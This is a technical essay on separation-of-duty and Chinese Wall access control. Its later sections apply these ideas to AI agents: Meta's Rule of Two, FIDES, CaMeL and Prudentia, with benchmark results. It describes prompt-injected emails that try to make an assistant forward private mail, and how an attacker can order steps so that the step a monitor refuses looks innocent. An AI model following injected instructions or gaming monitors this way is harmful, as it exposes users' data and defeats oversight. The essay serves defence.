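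Changes in permissions cause a further problem if the people under the policy can make them. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could ever get access to a certain file. The answer depends on who may open the file today, whether O'Hara may change that list, whether O'Hara may change who may change it, and so on. Li and colleagues' model leaves this out because it assumes that holding one permission never leads to another. In a real company, a clerk who may assign roles can acquire any permission that the roles contain. Unless something else limits those assignments, anyone calculating k has to count the clerk as already holding all of those permissions.

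### Who takes part, as well as how many

A rule that only sets how many people must take part in a task is often too crude. For example, a company may want a payment approved by a manager or, failing that, by two clerks. Li and Wang's *Beyond Separation of Duty* (2008) introduces an algebra for writing such requirements exactly. Each expression, called a term, describes the groups of people who may carry out a task. A role is any named set of users, and "All" stands for everyone.

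| Term | Groups that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| All ⊗ All ⊗ All | three different people |
| Manager ⊔ (Clerk ⊗ Clerk) | one manager, or two different clerks |
| Manager ⊙ Clerk | a manager and a clerk, or one person who is both |
| Manager ⊓ ¬{Alice, Bob} | one manager who is neither Alice nor Bob |
| (Accountant ⊔ Treasurer)⁺ | one or more people, each an accountant or a treasurer |

The symbol ⊗ expresses separation. A group satisfies φ ⊗ ψ if it can be split into two parts with no members in common, one satisfying φ and the other ψ. With ⊙, the two parts may overlap.

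Writing requirements this way exposes ambiguities in ordinary language. For example, "The task requires two accountants" could mean any of the following. In Li and Wang's notation, Accountant ⊗ Accountant means exactly two accountants and nobody else, (Accountant ⊗ Accountant) ⊙ All⁺ means two accountants plus anyone else who wants to join, and Accountant ⊗ Accountant⁺ means two or more people, all accountants.

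Only the version that lets anyone join can work as a static rule. If two accountants together hold all the permissions for a task, so does a group made up of those two and a gardener, because adding someone to a group never removes a permission from it. Dividing permissions can therefore guarantee that certain people take part, but it can't keep others out. To exclude the gardener, the system has to check who does each step.

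The algebra lets a company that uses AI agents require a human to take part in a task, which a plain count of principals can't do. Three copies of the same model, each with its own account, satisfy "at least three principals". If Person is the set of human employees, the term Person ⊗ All ⊗ All requires at least one of the three to be human. The easiest way to ensure this is to give only people a permission that the task requires.

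A task also needs enough permissions to divide. Wang and Li show in *Direct Static Enforcement of High-Level Security Policies* that a task with two permissions can never be made to require three people, because one person for each permission is always enough. A designer can solve this by adding steps whose only purpose is control. In Li and Wang's example, a company wants to share classified documents with its business partners. Coordinators receive the requests and send the documents, and administrators retrieve and prepare them, so no manager takes part. A security officer decides that at least two managers must be involved, so the system's designer adds approval steps for two different managers before anyone retrieves the document. As with Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys, each manager has to consent to the release as a whole.

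The extra expressiveness makes checking harder still. According to Wang and Li, deciding whether a system satisfies a static policy written in the algebra is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. Roughly, it is now hard to decide whether even one given group meets the requirement, and there may be very many groups to check. ⊗ alone makes the problem intractable in general. Checking is fast if a policy avoids ⊗ and uses ⊙ only to join terms that don't themselves contain ⊙, but such a policy can't require different people.

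Wang and Li's algorithm for the general case saves work by skipping irrelevant people and permissions. It also checks only groups that would lose a necessary permission if any member left, because a group passes whenever a smaller group within it passes.

### Someone has to name the combination

Li and colleagues explain that the writer of a static policy identifies a sensitive task, then the permissions it needs, and then how many people should have to cooperate to perform it. This is easy for purchases, because companies have long experience of how clerks steal. It is harder for composite harms, because the attacker chooses the combination of actions and the defender may never have thought of it.

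Checking every combination instead is impractical. A system with 50 permissions has 230,300 different sets of four. The company can't forbid them all, because many are harmless and employees or agents need some of them for ordinary work. Crampton (2002), in *Authorization and antichains*, proposes writing separation policies as collections of sets in which no set contains another. This shortens the work because a rule against one person holding a certain pair of permissions also covers every larger set that includes the pair, but somebody still has to recognise that the pair is dangerous.

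A computer can help by testing groups of agents, but only if the harmful outcome has been specified. Sahoo and Shenk named the restart of a stopped program as the outcome, which let them test every group of agents in their model computing facility.

Some harmful composites need only one permission. The accounts that copied Claude's abilities needed only permission to ask it questions, and the scheduling assistant that revealed a job interview needed only permission to offer free slots. The static policy requires k to be at least 2 and no larger than the number of permissions, so it can't apply where one permission is enough for the harm. A coding agent that may run any command presents much the same problem, since that permission can cover reading a file, altering it and sending it elsewhere. The company could replace it with several narrower permissions and give them to different agents.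 This helps only if the division separates steps that are dangerous together, so the company has to know which steps those are.

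## Dynamic separation of duty: deciding from the record of past steps

Dynamic separation of duty lets a clerk both place orders and make payments, but stops them from paying for their own orders. Before every step, the system checks who did the earlier steps of the same purchase. This prevents the fraud with less restriction than a static rule, under which a clerk who places orders may never pay for anything.

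### The check before each step

The company first lists its forbidden sets, which are combinations of actions that no single principal may complete on the same item. For purchases, one forbidden set is {order, pay}. Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, calls these "bad" sets and argues that a separation rule needs little more than a list of them and software that prevents any set from being completed.

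Let done(u, o) be the set of actions that principal u has already performed on item o. When u asks to perform action a on o, the system allows it if

u has permission for a, and done(u, o) ∪ {a} contains no forbidden set.

It then adds a to done(u, o). In the following run, two clerks, Ann and Ben, both have permission to order and to pay. The table leaves out the invoice and delivery steps.

| Request | Already on the record for that purchase | Decision |
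|---|---|---|
| Ann orders printers | nothing | allow |
| Ben orders paper | nothing | allow |
| Ann pays for the paper | Ben ordered | allow |
| Ann pays for the printers | Ann ordered | refuse |
| Ben pays for the printers | Ann ordered | allow |

Ann's two payments use the same permission, and the two invoices could show the same supplier and amount, so a filter that sees only the current step would have to treat the payments alike. Checking the record also stops Bob, who got round the static rule by placing an order before the company changed his permissions, because the order stays on the record after the change.

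This check is much easier than the static one because the system looks up one principal and one item instead of searching through groups of employees. To require three people for a purchase, it can count the names before the final step. If Ann ordered the goods and recorded the invoice, and Ben confirmed the delivery, a third person has to pay.

The record must be complete and up to date. If an agent sends two conflicting requests at once, and the system checks both before it records either, both will pass. The system must therefore check and record each request in a single operation.

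### Four versions of the rule

Researchers have used "dynamic separation of duty" to mean several different rules. Simon and Zurko (1997) sorted them into four versions in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, adding the last one themselves.

| Version | What it forbids | What one clerk can still do on a single purchase | Honest work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dynamic | using two conflicting roles at the same time | everything, by switching roles in between | keeping both roles open to work on different purchases |
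| Object-based | acting on an item one has already acted on | one action | recording the invoice for one's own order |
| Operational | holding roles that together allow every action in the task | all but one of the actions | doing every action, each on a different purchase |
| History-based | performing every action in the task on the same item | all but one of the actions | none of the above |

*Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) is the source of the object-based version, and describes how offices process invoices. Officially, data entry clerks enter them, purchasing officers verify them, and supervisors authorise payment. In practice, an officer with nothing to do helps to enter a backlog, and a supervisor verifies a complicated invoice personally. But according to Nash and Poland, an officer never verifies an invoice they entered, and a supervisor never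 authorises payment of one they verified. To allow people to help with other steps while forbidding these dangerous combinations, their rule lets a user perform an action on an item only if they have permission for that type of action and have performed no other action on that item.

This is stricter than many companies need, since the person who places an order can often record the invoice too. The operational version allows that, but it looks only at which actions a clerk's roles contain, so it is as rigid as a static rule. Simon and Zurko's history-based version is meant to combine the freedoms of both.

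Taken literally, though, this rule stops a clerk from doing all four steps of a purchase but not from doing the first three, and an honest colleague may then pay for printers that never existed. The company also needs shorter forbidden sets, such as {order, confirm delivery}, and should write them in terms of actions or permissions, not roles. Ahn and Sandhu (1999) point out in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints* that someone may put two conflicting permissions into the same role by mistake, and a rule about conflicting roles would then miss the conflict.

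Simon and Zurko also distinguish rules in which the order of steps matters from rules in which it doesn't. A purchase may need two approvals in either order, but both must come after someone has filled in the form. Crampton would leave the order of steps out of separation rules, because a well-designed finance program won't issue a cheque that nobody has raised. That is reasonable for software with a fixed procedure, but less safe for an agent that can call its tools in any order.

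### The history matrix

The simple version depends only on which roles a clerk is using now, and the operational version only on which actions the clerk's roles contain. The object-based and history-based versions need a record of past actions, and Simon and Zurko describe one general enough for both. It is a three-dimensional table of ones and zeros, with principals along one side, actions along another and targets (the items acted on) along the third. An entry is 1 if that principal has performed that action on that target. After the run above, it looks like this when laid flat:

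| | Printers: order | Printers: pay | Paper: order | Paper: pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each clerk has both placed orders and made payments, but never for the same purchase. The matrix generalises the one that computer scientists had devised for the Chinese Wall, a history-based policy that bars anyone who has read one company's files from reading its competitors' files.

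For 100 clerks, four actions and 10,000 purchases, the matrix has 4 million entries and fits in half a megabyte, so storage is hardly a problem. Deciding what belongs in one row or column is harder. If each account has its own row, a clerk with two accounts can order with one and pay with the other. Simon and Zurko therefore group all of a user's accounts, which works only if the company knows who owns each account.

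A rule that checks each item separately can miss fraud that spans two items. A clerk might register a fake supplier in one part of the system and approve a payment to it in another, without breaking the rule for either item. Simon and Zurko's definition covers "collections" of targets for this reason, but someone has to specify which items belong together.

### Forms that carry their own history

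A system can also keep the record with the item. *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (Sandhu, 1988) proposed attaching to each item an expression that lists the steps it may go through and becomes a history as people carry them out. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) compares this to a paper voucher, which collects signatures as it moves from desk to desk, so the next person can see who has already signed. A computer usually keeps the voucher in a database and the signatures in a separate audit log.

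Sandhu's example is a voucher for a cheque, which starts with this expression:

prepare • clerk; approve • supervisor; issue • clerk

Each entry consists of an action and the role that may perform it. When Tom prepares the voucher and Dick approves it, their names replace the roles:

prepare • Tom; approve • Dick; issue • clerk

Tom is a clerk, but the system blocks him if he now tries to issue the cheque, because every name in the expression must be different. Once Harry issues it, the expression records the complete history of the voucher.

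This works because a voucher goes through a dozen steps at most. A bank account may have hundreds of debits and credits, and a company with a few dozen clerks can't assign a different clerk to each. Sandhu therefore lets accounts change only as a side effect of work on vouchers, and enforces most of the separation on the vouchers. Each account keeps a short history, including who opened it, so the system can stop Dick from approving cheques drawn on an account he opened. This is one way to catch a conflict between two items.

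Sandhu reports that Clark and Wilson thought dynamic separation so difficult that official security criteria should at most make it optional. He replied that it only needed the right mechanism. He also thought companies could not do without it, because supervisors fill in for clerks at lunchtime and during holidays. Under a purely static scheme, a supervisor who can do a clerk's work could prepare a voucher and then approve it.

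Nash and Poland suggest a similar mechanism. Each item has a label with a space for every type of action. Each space contains either a user's name or a marker for "not permitted" or "not yet executed". If someone changes the data in a way that invalidates an earlier step, the system replaces the name for that step with "not yet executed", and somebody has to do the step again.

Nash and Poland also consider what happens when the only person around who may authorise a payment, say over lunch, is the one who verified the invoice. They warn that if the rules offer no way out, staff will break them, for example by borrowing passwords. So they let a second qualified person repeat the verification and replace the first person's name, which frees the first person to authorise the payment. Sandhu would even let the second person take over the signature without repeating the work. This is convenient,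 but if that person signs without looking, one employee has in effect done both steps while the record shows two people.

Sandhu also argued that the three steps should stay separate when programs make the decisions, though some people had seen no point in this. He wanted three separate programs and a rule that no programmer may modify all of them. By the same reasoning, three AI agents with different names provide little separation if one person writes the instructions for all three.

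### Why the standard's "dynamic" constraint is not enough

The American standard for role-based access control uses the term "dynamic separation of duty" for something close to Simon and Zurko's simple version. It stops a user from activating two exclusive roles in the same session, but a clerk can get around it by logging in twice. Li and colleagues explain that this flaw is fundamental because every session has exactly one user. A task that needs two people therefore takes at least two sessions, and a constraint that applies only within a session can't govern it.

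Adding more roles does not fix this. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr (2003), in *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties*, prove that the standard model cannot express Nash and Poland's rule as long as there are fewer roles than permissions. The model describes what a role allows, but not what anyone has done. Under that rule, a supervisor may enter, verify or authorise any invoice, but may do only one of these for each invoice. The closest the model can come is to forbid anyone from activating roles that allow two actions on the same invoice. But the supervisor role alone allows all three, so no supervisor could work. To avoid this, the company would need a separate role for each action on each invoice, or 3,000 roles for 1,000 invoices.

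Mossakowski and colleagues therefore add an execution history to the model, which records the actions that each session performs on each item. The model can then express both the object-based and the history-based rule. But it still can't express that verification must come before payment, and it restricts only which actions take place, not the user's permissions.

Their second addition, temporal logic, deals with both. This is ordinary logic with extra operators such as "at some earlier time" and "always in the future". The history-based rule then becomes a condition on what a user may do next:

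u may perform a on o only if there is another action b in the task that u has never performed on o.

Under a second condition, nobody may authorise payment of an invoice until someone has verified it. Permissions therefore change as the work proceeds, which was not possible with the standard's roles and sessions.

### When the rule blocks honest work

A system that only checks whether someone has completed a forbidden set of steps can leave a purchase stuck. Say that Ann or Ben may place the order, only Ann may authorise payment, and the two steps need different people. If Ann places the order, she breaks no rule, but nobody can authorise the payment. To prevent this, the system has to stop Ann from placing the order, even though she has permission and the record shows no earlier steps.

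To do this, it must look ahead. *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Crampton, Gutin and Yeo, 2012) defines this task precisely. A workflow is a set of steps, some of which must come before others. A plan π assigns a user π(s) to each step s. The plan is valid if every user has permission for their steps and it breaks no constraint, such as π(order) ≠ π(pay). The workflow satisfiability problem is to find a valid plan or show that none exists. In the example, the only valid plan is for Ben to order and Ann to pay.

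If the system assigns everyone at the start, it has to solve the problem only once. Many systems instead assign people as steps come up, or let them choose from a list. Crampton and colleagues explain that such a system must solve the problem again before each choice, keeping each finished step assigned to the person who did it. If the proposed choice would leave no valid plan, the system must refuse it.

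An early method by Bertino and colleagues expressed the constraints as a logic program and computed the valid ways to complete the work. According to *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (2017), the method's running time grows exponentially and it handles only workflows whose steps follow a single sequence. Crampton doubted that the method would work for large applications.

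Wang and Li proved in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* (2007) that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed plan is easy to check but no known method always finds one quickly. It remains NP-complete even if every constraint only requires two steps to have different users. The proof uses the problem of colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Each point becomes a step, each colour a user, and each connection a pair of steps that need different users.

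Wang and Li note that the hard cases in this proof have far more steps than users, while real companies usually have far more users than steps. They show that if the constraints only require steps to have the same user or different users, the running time grows steeply with the number of steps but only in proportion to the rest of the problem. When all the constraints require different users, this is because a workflow of k steps can leave any step with at least k qualified people until last, since the other steps use up at most k−1 of them. The system has to search only among steps with fewer than k qualified people. For a purchase with four steps and 100 clerks, it searches at most 3⁴ = 81 plans, compared with 100 million if it tries every clerk for every step. With ten steps, the limit is about 3.5 billion, which is no longer trivial for a check before each action.

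Companies may also care how two people are related. *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments* (Botha and Eloff, 2001) gives the example of two brothers, John and Jack, who should not approve each other's orders. Such a rule makes collusion harder than a rule that only compares names. But Wang and Li prove that when constraints can use arbitrary relations between users, the shortcut is almost certainly unavailable. Trying all the plans may still be acceptable for a short workflow.

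People can also fall ill halfway through. Wang and Li ask whether the work can still finish if up to t users are absent. If all the absences come before the start, checking this is at least as hard as finding a plan. If people may drop out during the work, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as are many questions about who can force a win in a board game, because the system has to find a way to finish the work under every possible sequence of absences.

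### What a monitor has to store

A monitor that enforces such rules watches each step and halts the work before a step breaks the policy. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are policies that some specific bad thing never happens. Such a policy meets three conditions:

- Each run is acceptable or unacceptable by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
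- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Separation of duty meets all three conditions, since the violation is complete the moment Ann pays for her own order. A policy that every paying customer eventually gets the goods doesn't meet them, because a late delivery may still arrive. A monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but can't make the seller deliver. Policies against information leaks often fail the first condition. Each run of the scheduling assistant was acceptable on its own, but the difference between two runs revealed the job interview.

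A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property. The monitor must also be able to observe and stop every relevant action, and the program it watches must not be able to tamper with it. Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to store only one bit, which records whether the program has read a file yet. Observing every message is harder, because a system may have many ways to send one, some of them deep inside the system. An agent that can run any command would have a very large number of ways to send a message.

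In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine the result by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the arrival of a delivery van. If the monitor can't prevent the last action in a forbidden set, it has to refuse an earlier one. It will then also stop honest work that would never have reached the last action.

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, asks how little a monitor can store. His monitors keep only the set of actions they have allowed so far, without their order. The history matrix contains the same information, which is enough to enforce forbidden sets, Chinese Wall rules, and a policy that sorts programs by what they do. In Fong's example of such a policy, a browser may use the network and an editor may read the user's files, but no program may do both. A program that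 connects to the network is then treated as a browser and loses access to the files.

A monitor that stores only the unordered set of past actions can't enforce every policy. Fong proves this with a policy that allows four actions only in the order a, b, c, d or the order b, a, d, c. After a and b, the monitor has stored {a, b} whichever came first. It must allow c next to permit the first sequence and d next to permit the second, so it also allows a, b, d, c, which the policy forbids.

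The same problem occurs in an office. Suppose a manager approves an order for two printers, and a clerk then changes it to twenty. The set of past actions is {edit, approve}, just as it would be if the manager had approved the final version, so a monitor with only this set can't distinguish the two cases. Nash and Poland's label distinguishes them because the system deletes the approval when someone changes the order.

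For other composites, the monitor must track an amount. To catch the service agents' separate credits, which together exceeded the company's cap, it would need a running total of the credits each customer had received from all the agents, because a list of who had granted credits would not show the amount.

Fong arranges policies by how much of the past a monitor must store to enforce them, from the complete sequence of actions down to nothing. Filters on single steps can enforce only the policies that need no memory. Enforcing forbidden sets requires some memory, but much less than a full transcript.

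### Why the refused step may look innocent

Unless it looks ahead, a monitor for forbidden sets refuses only the action that would complete a set, so the order of the actions determines which one it refuses. In Fong's example, a program that uses the network first can't then read the user's files, and one that reads the files first can't then use the network. An attacker who knows the rule can therefore save the most ordinary-looking step for last. Ann's payment for the printers looks ordinary because it correctly pays a correct invoice and she has permission to make it.

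This matters when a person reviews refusals. If the reviewer sees only the refused payment, the refusal will look like a false alarm, and they may well approve the payment. The system should also show them the earlier steps, in this case that Ann placed the order, which is easy because it used those entries to refuse the payment. Learned monitors, which score a sequence without a list of forbidden sets, can't always give such a clear reason.

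By the time the monitor refuses a step, all the other steps have taken place. In the purchase example, this does little damage because the company still has its money and can cancel the order. It is more serious when the steps reveal information, because nobody can take back an answer that an attacker has already read. The final step may be to combine the answers, which the attacker can do on a private computer where the monitor cannot block it. The monitor can then refuse only the last question, and the attacker may be able to guess the answer.

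## Chinese Wall policies: what has been read limits what comes next

The Chinese Wall policy keeps people from combining secrets by restricting what they may read. Once someone has read one company's confidential files, they may no longer read those of its competitors.

Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) turned this practice of financial firms into a mathematical model. Its typical user is a market analyst whose firm advises other companies. An analyst who knows one bank's plans must not advise a rival bank, but may advise an oil company. In Britain at the time, the stock exchange's rules on such walls had the force of law, and a firm that enforced them had a defence against certain criminal charges.

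### The read rule

In the model, an object is a file about a single company. All the objects about one company form a company dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. The dataset that contains object o is written ds(o), and its conflict class is written coi(o). A subject, for now, is a person who uses the system. The system keeps a table of which subjects have read which objects. Simon and Zurko later extended this table into their general history matrix.

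Subject s may read object o if, for every object o′ that s has already read,

ds(o′) = ds(o) or coi(o′) ≠ coi(o).

A request succeeds only if everything the analyst has read so far concerns either the company in the request or a company in a different conflict class. A new analyst has read nothing, so the first request always succeeds.

Suppose that Bank A and Bank B form one conflict class, and an oil company is alone in another. Two analysts, John and Jane, start work:

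| Request | Already read | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| John reads Bank A's files | nothing | allow |
| John reads the oil company's files | Bank A | allow |
| John reads Bank B's files | Bank A, oil company | refuse |
| Jane reads Bank B's files | nothing | allow |
| Jane reads the oil company's files | Bank B | allow |

John was also free to start with Bank B, and the system would then have closed Bank A to him. A firm could instead assign companies to analysts in advance. With three conflict classes of three companies each, there are 27 ways to give an analyst one company from each class. But Brewer and Nash point out that if an analyst falls ill, the manager can't safely give the work to a colleague without knowing what that colleague has already read, and a list of permissions does not show this.

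Brewer and Nash prove that a subject can reach at most one dataset in each conflict class. So if a class contains n datasets, the firm needs at least n subjects for every dataset to have a reader. The minimum number of subjects is therefore the size of the largest class, which is two in the example.

The minimum number of analysts may not be enough if they choose badly. Brewer and Nash imagine five analysts who each read a different car maker's files but all pick the same oil company. None of them may then read a second oil company's files. To avoid this, the system would have to look ahead before allowing a read, just as it had to stop Ann from placing an order that only she could pay for.

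### The write rule

The read rule alone does not keep the banks' secrets apart. John may read Bank A's files and write in the oil company's file, which Jane may read. If he copies Bank A's lending plans into that file, Jane, who has already read Bank B's files, learns them too. The two analysts have then produced a composite harm without breaking the read rule. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, describes how the same leak can happen without John's knowledge, through a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden harmful function that copies the information while John uses the program for something else.

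Brewer and Nash therefore add a write rule. Subject s may write to object o only if

- the read rule allows s to access o, and
- s can read no unsanitised object o′ for which ds(o′) ≠ ds(o).

Sanitised information has been disguised so that readers can't tell which company it concerns. Brewer and Nash put all of it in one dataset, the only one in its conflict class, so that everyone may read it. They prove that unsanitised information never leaves its company's dataset, while sanitised information can flow anywhere.

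The proof assumes that the disguise works. Brewer and Nash warn that this requires enough data to stop readers from working out the source. The average profit of two banks would not be enough, because John knows Bank A's profit and can subtract it from twice the average to get Bank B's.

### Separating the person from the program

The write rule stops the leak, but it also prevents most of John's work. Sandhu observes that someone who has read one company's files may write only to that company's dataset, and someone who has read two companies' files may not write at all. If John reads the files of both Bank A and the oil company, which he is allowed to do, he can't file a report on either.

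Sandhu traces the problem to the word "subject", which in the original model covers both a consultant and any program he runs. A write rule cannot stop a dishonest consultant from leaking information, since he can do so by telephone, but it can stop a Trojan horse in one of his programs from leaking it. Sandhu therefore applies the read rule to the person and the write rule to each running program.

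In this scheme, users and files have labels with one entry for each conflict class. The entry names the company whose information the user has read or the file contains, or is ⊥ if there is none. After John has read both companies' files, his label is [Bank A, Oil]. A user's label can gain entries but never lose them. Each time John logs in, he chooses how much of his label to use, and every program he starts in that session has the label he chose. In the stricter of Sandhu's two versions, a program may write only to files with exactly its own label:

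| Label of the session | Files its programs may read | Files they may write |
|---|---|---|
| [⊥, ⊥] | public | public |
| [Bank A, ⊥] | public, Bank A | Bank A |
| [⊥, Oil] | public, oil company | oil company |
| [Bank A, Oil] | all of these, and joint reports | joint reports |

John can now do all his work, though in separate sessions. A Trojan horse in a Bank A session can't write to the oil company's file. In a joint session it can write only to joint reports, which Jane can't open because their label includes Bank A. John could still remember something from a Bank A session and later type it into the oil company's file. Sandhu accepts this risk because the firm already has to trust John not to tell Jane such things by telephone.

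*On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) also relaxes the write rule, but compensates by adding new conflicts as information moves. Under such a rule, John could write in the oil company's file, but the file would then conflict with Bank B, so Jane could no longer read it.

### Conflicts that do not carry over

Conflict classes only work if company X conflicts with company Z whenever X conflicts with Y and Y conflicts with Z. Lin (1989), in *Chinese wall security policy*, proposed a modified model in the same year as the original. According to *The Limes Security Model for Information Flow Control*, Lin observed that conflicts of interest are mutual but do not generally carry over from one pair of companies to the next.

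Suppose a financial group sells both loans and insurance, so it competes with a bank and with an insurer. If all three companies are in one conflict class, the bank's analyst can't advise the insurer, even though the bank and the insurer don't compete with each other. Any other way of sorting the companies into classes misses a real conflict.

The remedy is to list the pairs that conflict and refuse a read only if the new dataset conflicts with one the analyst has already read. Two analysts are then enough for these three companies, because one can take both the bank and the insurer, while a single conflict class would need three. For a long list of pairs, finding the smallest number of analysts is the same network-colouring problem that makes workflows hard to plan. Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024) report in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* that Lin's idea has become mainstream and that a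 version of the Chinese Wall for the Unix operating system uses such a list.

### Permissions that end when reading begins

Capozucca and colleagues mainly examine Brewer and Nash's original model. They found that it doesn't specify whether permission to write to a file also counts as having read it. If such permission doesn't count as reading, an analyst who has read nothing confidential may write to every dataset, which is harmless because the analyst has no secrets to pass on. The researchers disagreed among themselves about which interpretation Brewer and Nash intended, but showed that both are safe and can coexist in one system.

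They also point out that John loses permission to write in Bank A's files once he reads the oil company's, although nobody has withdrawn it. In the original model this happens automatically, because the system checks the write rule before every write. A system that saves time by storing John's permission must either delete it when he reads the new file or refuse the read. Capozucca and colleagues suggest warning John before he reads the file, since he may prefer to keep writing. When they tried a version that kept old write permissions after new reads, their software reported that it broke the write rule.

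Using the tightened definitions, Capozucca and colleagues verified all of Brewer and Nash's theorems by computer. An automated solver called {log} did most of the verification, but the theorem about information flow also needed the proof assistant Coq. That theorem covers what information can reach a file through a chain in which someone reads one file and writes in another, someone else reads the second file and writes in a third, and so on. They leave for future work the stronger check that no person can receive information about two competitors, even indirectly.

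### The Rule of Two

Like a Trojan horse program, an AI agent acts with its user's permissions and can be turned against that user, for example by an instruction injected into an email. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) traces one defence back to the Chinese Wall and related models, which share the idea that restrictions on data carry forward when the data is used. Agents need such restrictions because they could otherwise get around the rules on a confidential document by summarising it first.

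Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple version. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. In Meta's example, a spam message tells an email assistant to collect private messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. This attack fails if the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, has no access to private data, or needs approval to write to strangers.

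The three properties form a forbidden set, like the order and payment for a single purchase. A list of conflicting pairs could not express this rule, because any two of the properties are acceptable together. An agent may also change its properties during a session. For instance, it can browse the web and then open internal systems if it loses the ability to communicate at that point, much as John loses permission to write.

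Meta reports no measurements of how well the rule works. It warns that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, and that a user may confirm a warning without thinking. The rule is also coarse, since it applies equally to an agent that only counts its unread messages and one that follows instructions in them.

### Labels that restrict later tool calls

Information-flow control is more precise because it labels each piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. One part of each label states whether the data is trusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The other part lists who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D another, then only B and C may read a text based on both:

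{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

The system checks the labels before each tool call. One rule allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision to take it. Another allows a message only if all its recipients are permitted to read everything that went into it. A company can apply either or both rules to tools that send data.

With these labels, an agent could read both banks' files. But if nobody may read both, the list of permitted readers for a comparison of the banks is empty, and the agent can't send it to anyone. Brewer and Nash's rule would have blocked the second read. By default, FIDES does not check the agent's replies to its user, so an analyst could ask for the comparison and read it in the reply. Costa and colleagues note that a company can extend the checks to replies. It can also have the system keep a history of actions and labels and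 enforce rules about that history, which is enough to implement Brewer and Nash's rule.

In the simplest design, a single untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent can take no further consequential actions. Like the original write rule, this is safe but stops useful work, and again the solution is to separate two roles that one subject had combined. One model plans and calls tools, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. If a user wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague, the work proceeds as follows:

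1. The planning model requests the emails. The system stores them under a name, such as emails_0, and shows the planning model only the name.
2. The planning model asks the second model to summarise emails_0, and the system stores the result as summary_0.
3. The planning model sends summary_0 to the colleague.

An injection in one of the emails can distort the summary, but it can't change the recipient, because the planning model never reads the emails. When the plan depends on the text, the system can limit the second model to answering yes or no, so the untrusted text contributes at most one bit to the plan.

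CaMeL, another system from 2025, also separates planning from data processing. It tracks which values depend on which others and checks its policies at tool calls (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*). The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). This plan can't depend on what the tools return (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). That makes it hard to carry out a request such as "do the tasks on today's list". In FIDES the planning model may open the stored list, but the system then treats the conversation as untrusted.

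### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work, banking and travel booking while some of the data they read contains injections. FIDES stopped every attack when its checks were on. Without the checks, attacks succeeded against all the designs, including FIDES, so hiding text from the planning model was not enough. Stopping every attack is the expected result, because the checks follow fixed rules and the researchers had chosen suitable policies. The test does not show how accurately a company would label its own data.

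Kolluri and colleagues report that fixed rules of this kind had lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. Hiding the text explains little of that drop, since task completion for FIDES with its checks off was only 6.3 percent lower than for a basic agent. With the rules enforced on both, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16 percent more with o1.

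Kolluri and colleagues consider the 30 percent figure misleading. In those comparisons the protected agents had to finish without help, while the unprotected ones could act freely. In practice, many companies require a person to approve an unprotected agent's consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how many tasks each agent completed without needing any approval. These are their results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini:

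| Agent | Tasks completed without approval (%) |
|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every consequential action | 24.3 |
| Basic with labels | 35.5 |
| FIDES | 50.1 |
| Prudentia | 59.1 |

Prudentia, their own design, gives the planning model the rules and labels so it can plan around them. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user answers once instead of ten times, and can consider the tasks together if the system displays the email. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed 73.2 percent of tasks, compared with 75.7 percent for FIDES.

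On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated GitLab and Reddit websites, injections diverted the basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases, depending on the site and the model. None diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. These tasks suit the method unusually well because the agent only has to upvote a post or comment on it and never needs to read untrusted text. All the models named here are now old, and newer ones might complete more tasks, but the blocking depends on the labels and rules, not on the model's skill.

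*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents that work together, with separate channels for trusted instructions and for data from tools. The researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable results, because the planning model writes the code that handles the output before seeing any of it. They consider this a modest task that a company does once for each set of tools.

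### When the context is cleared but the files remain

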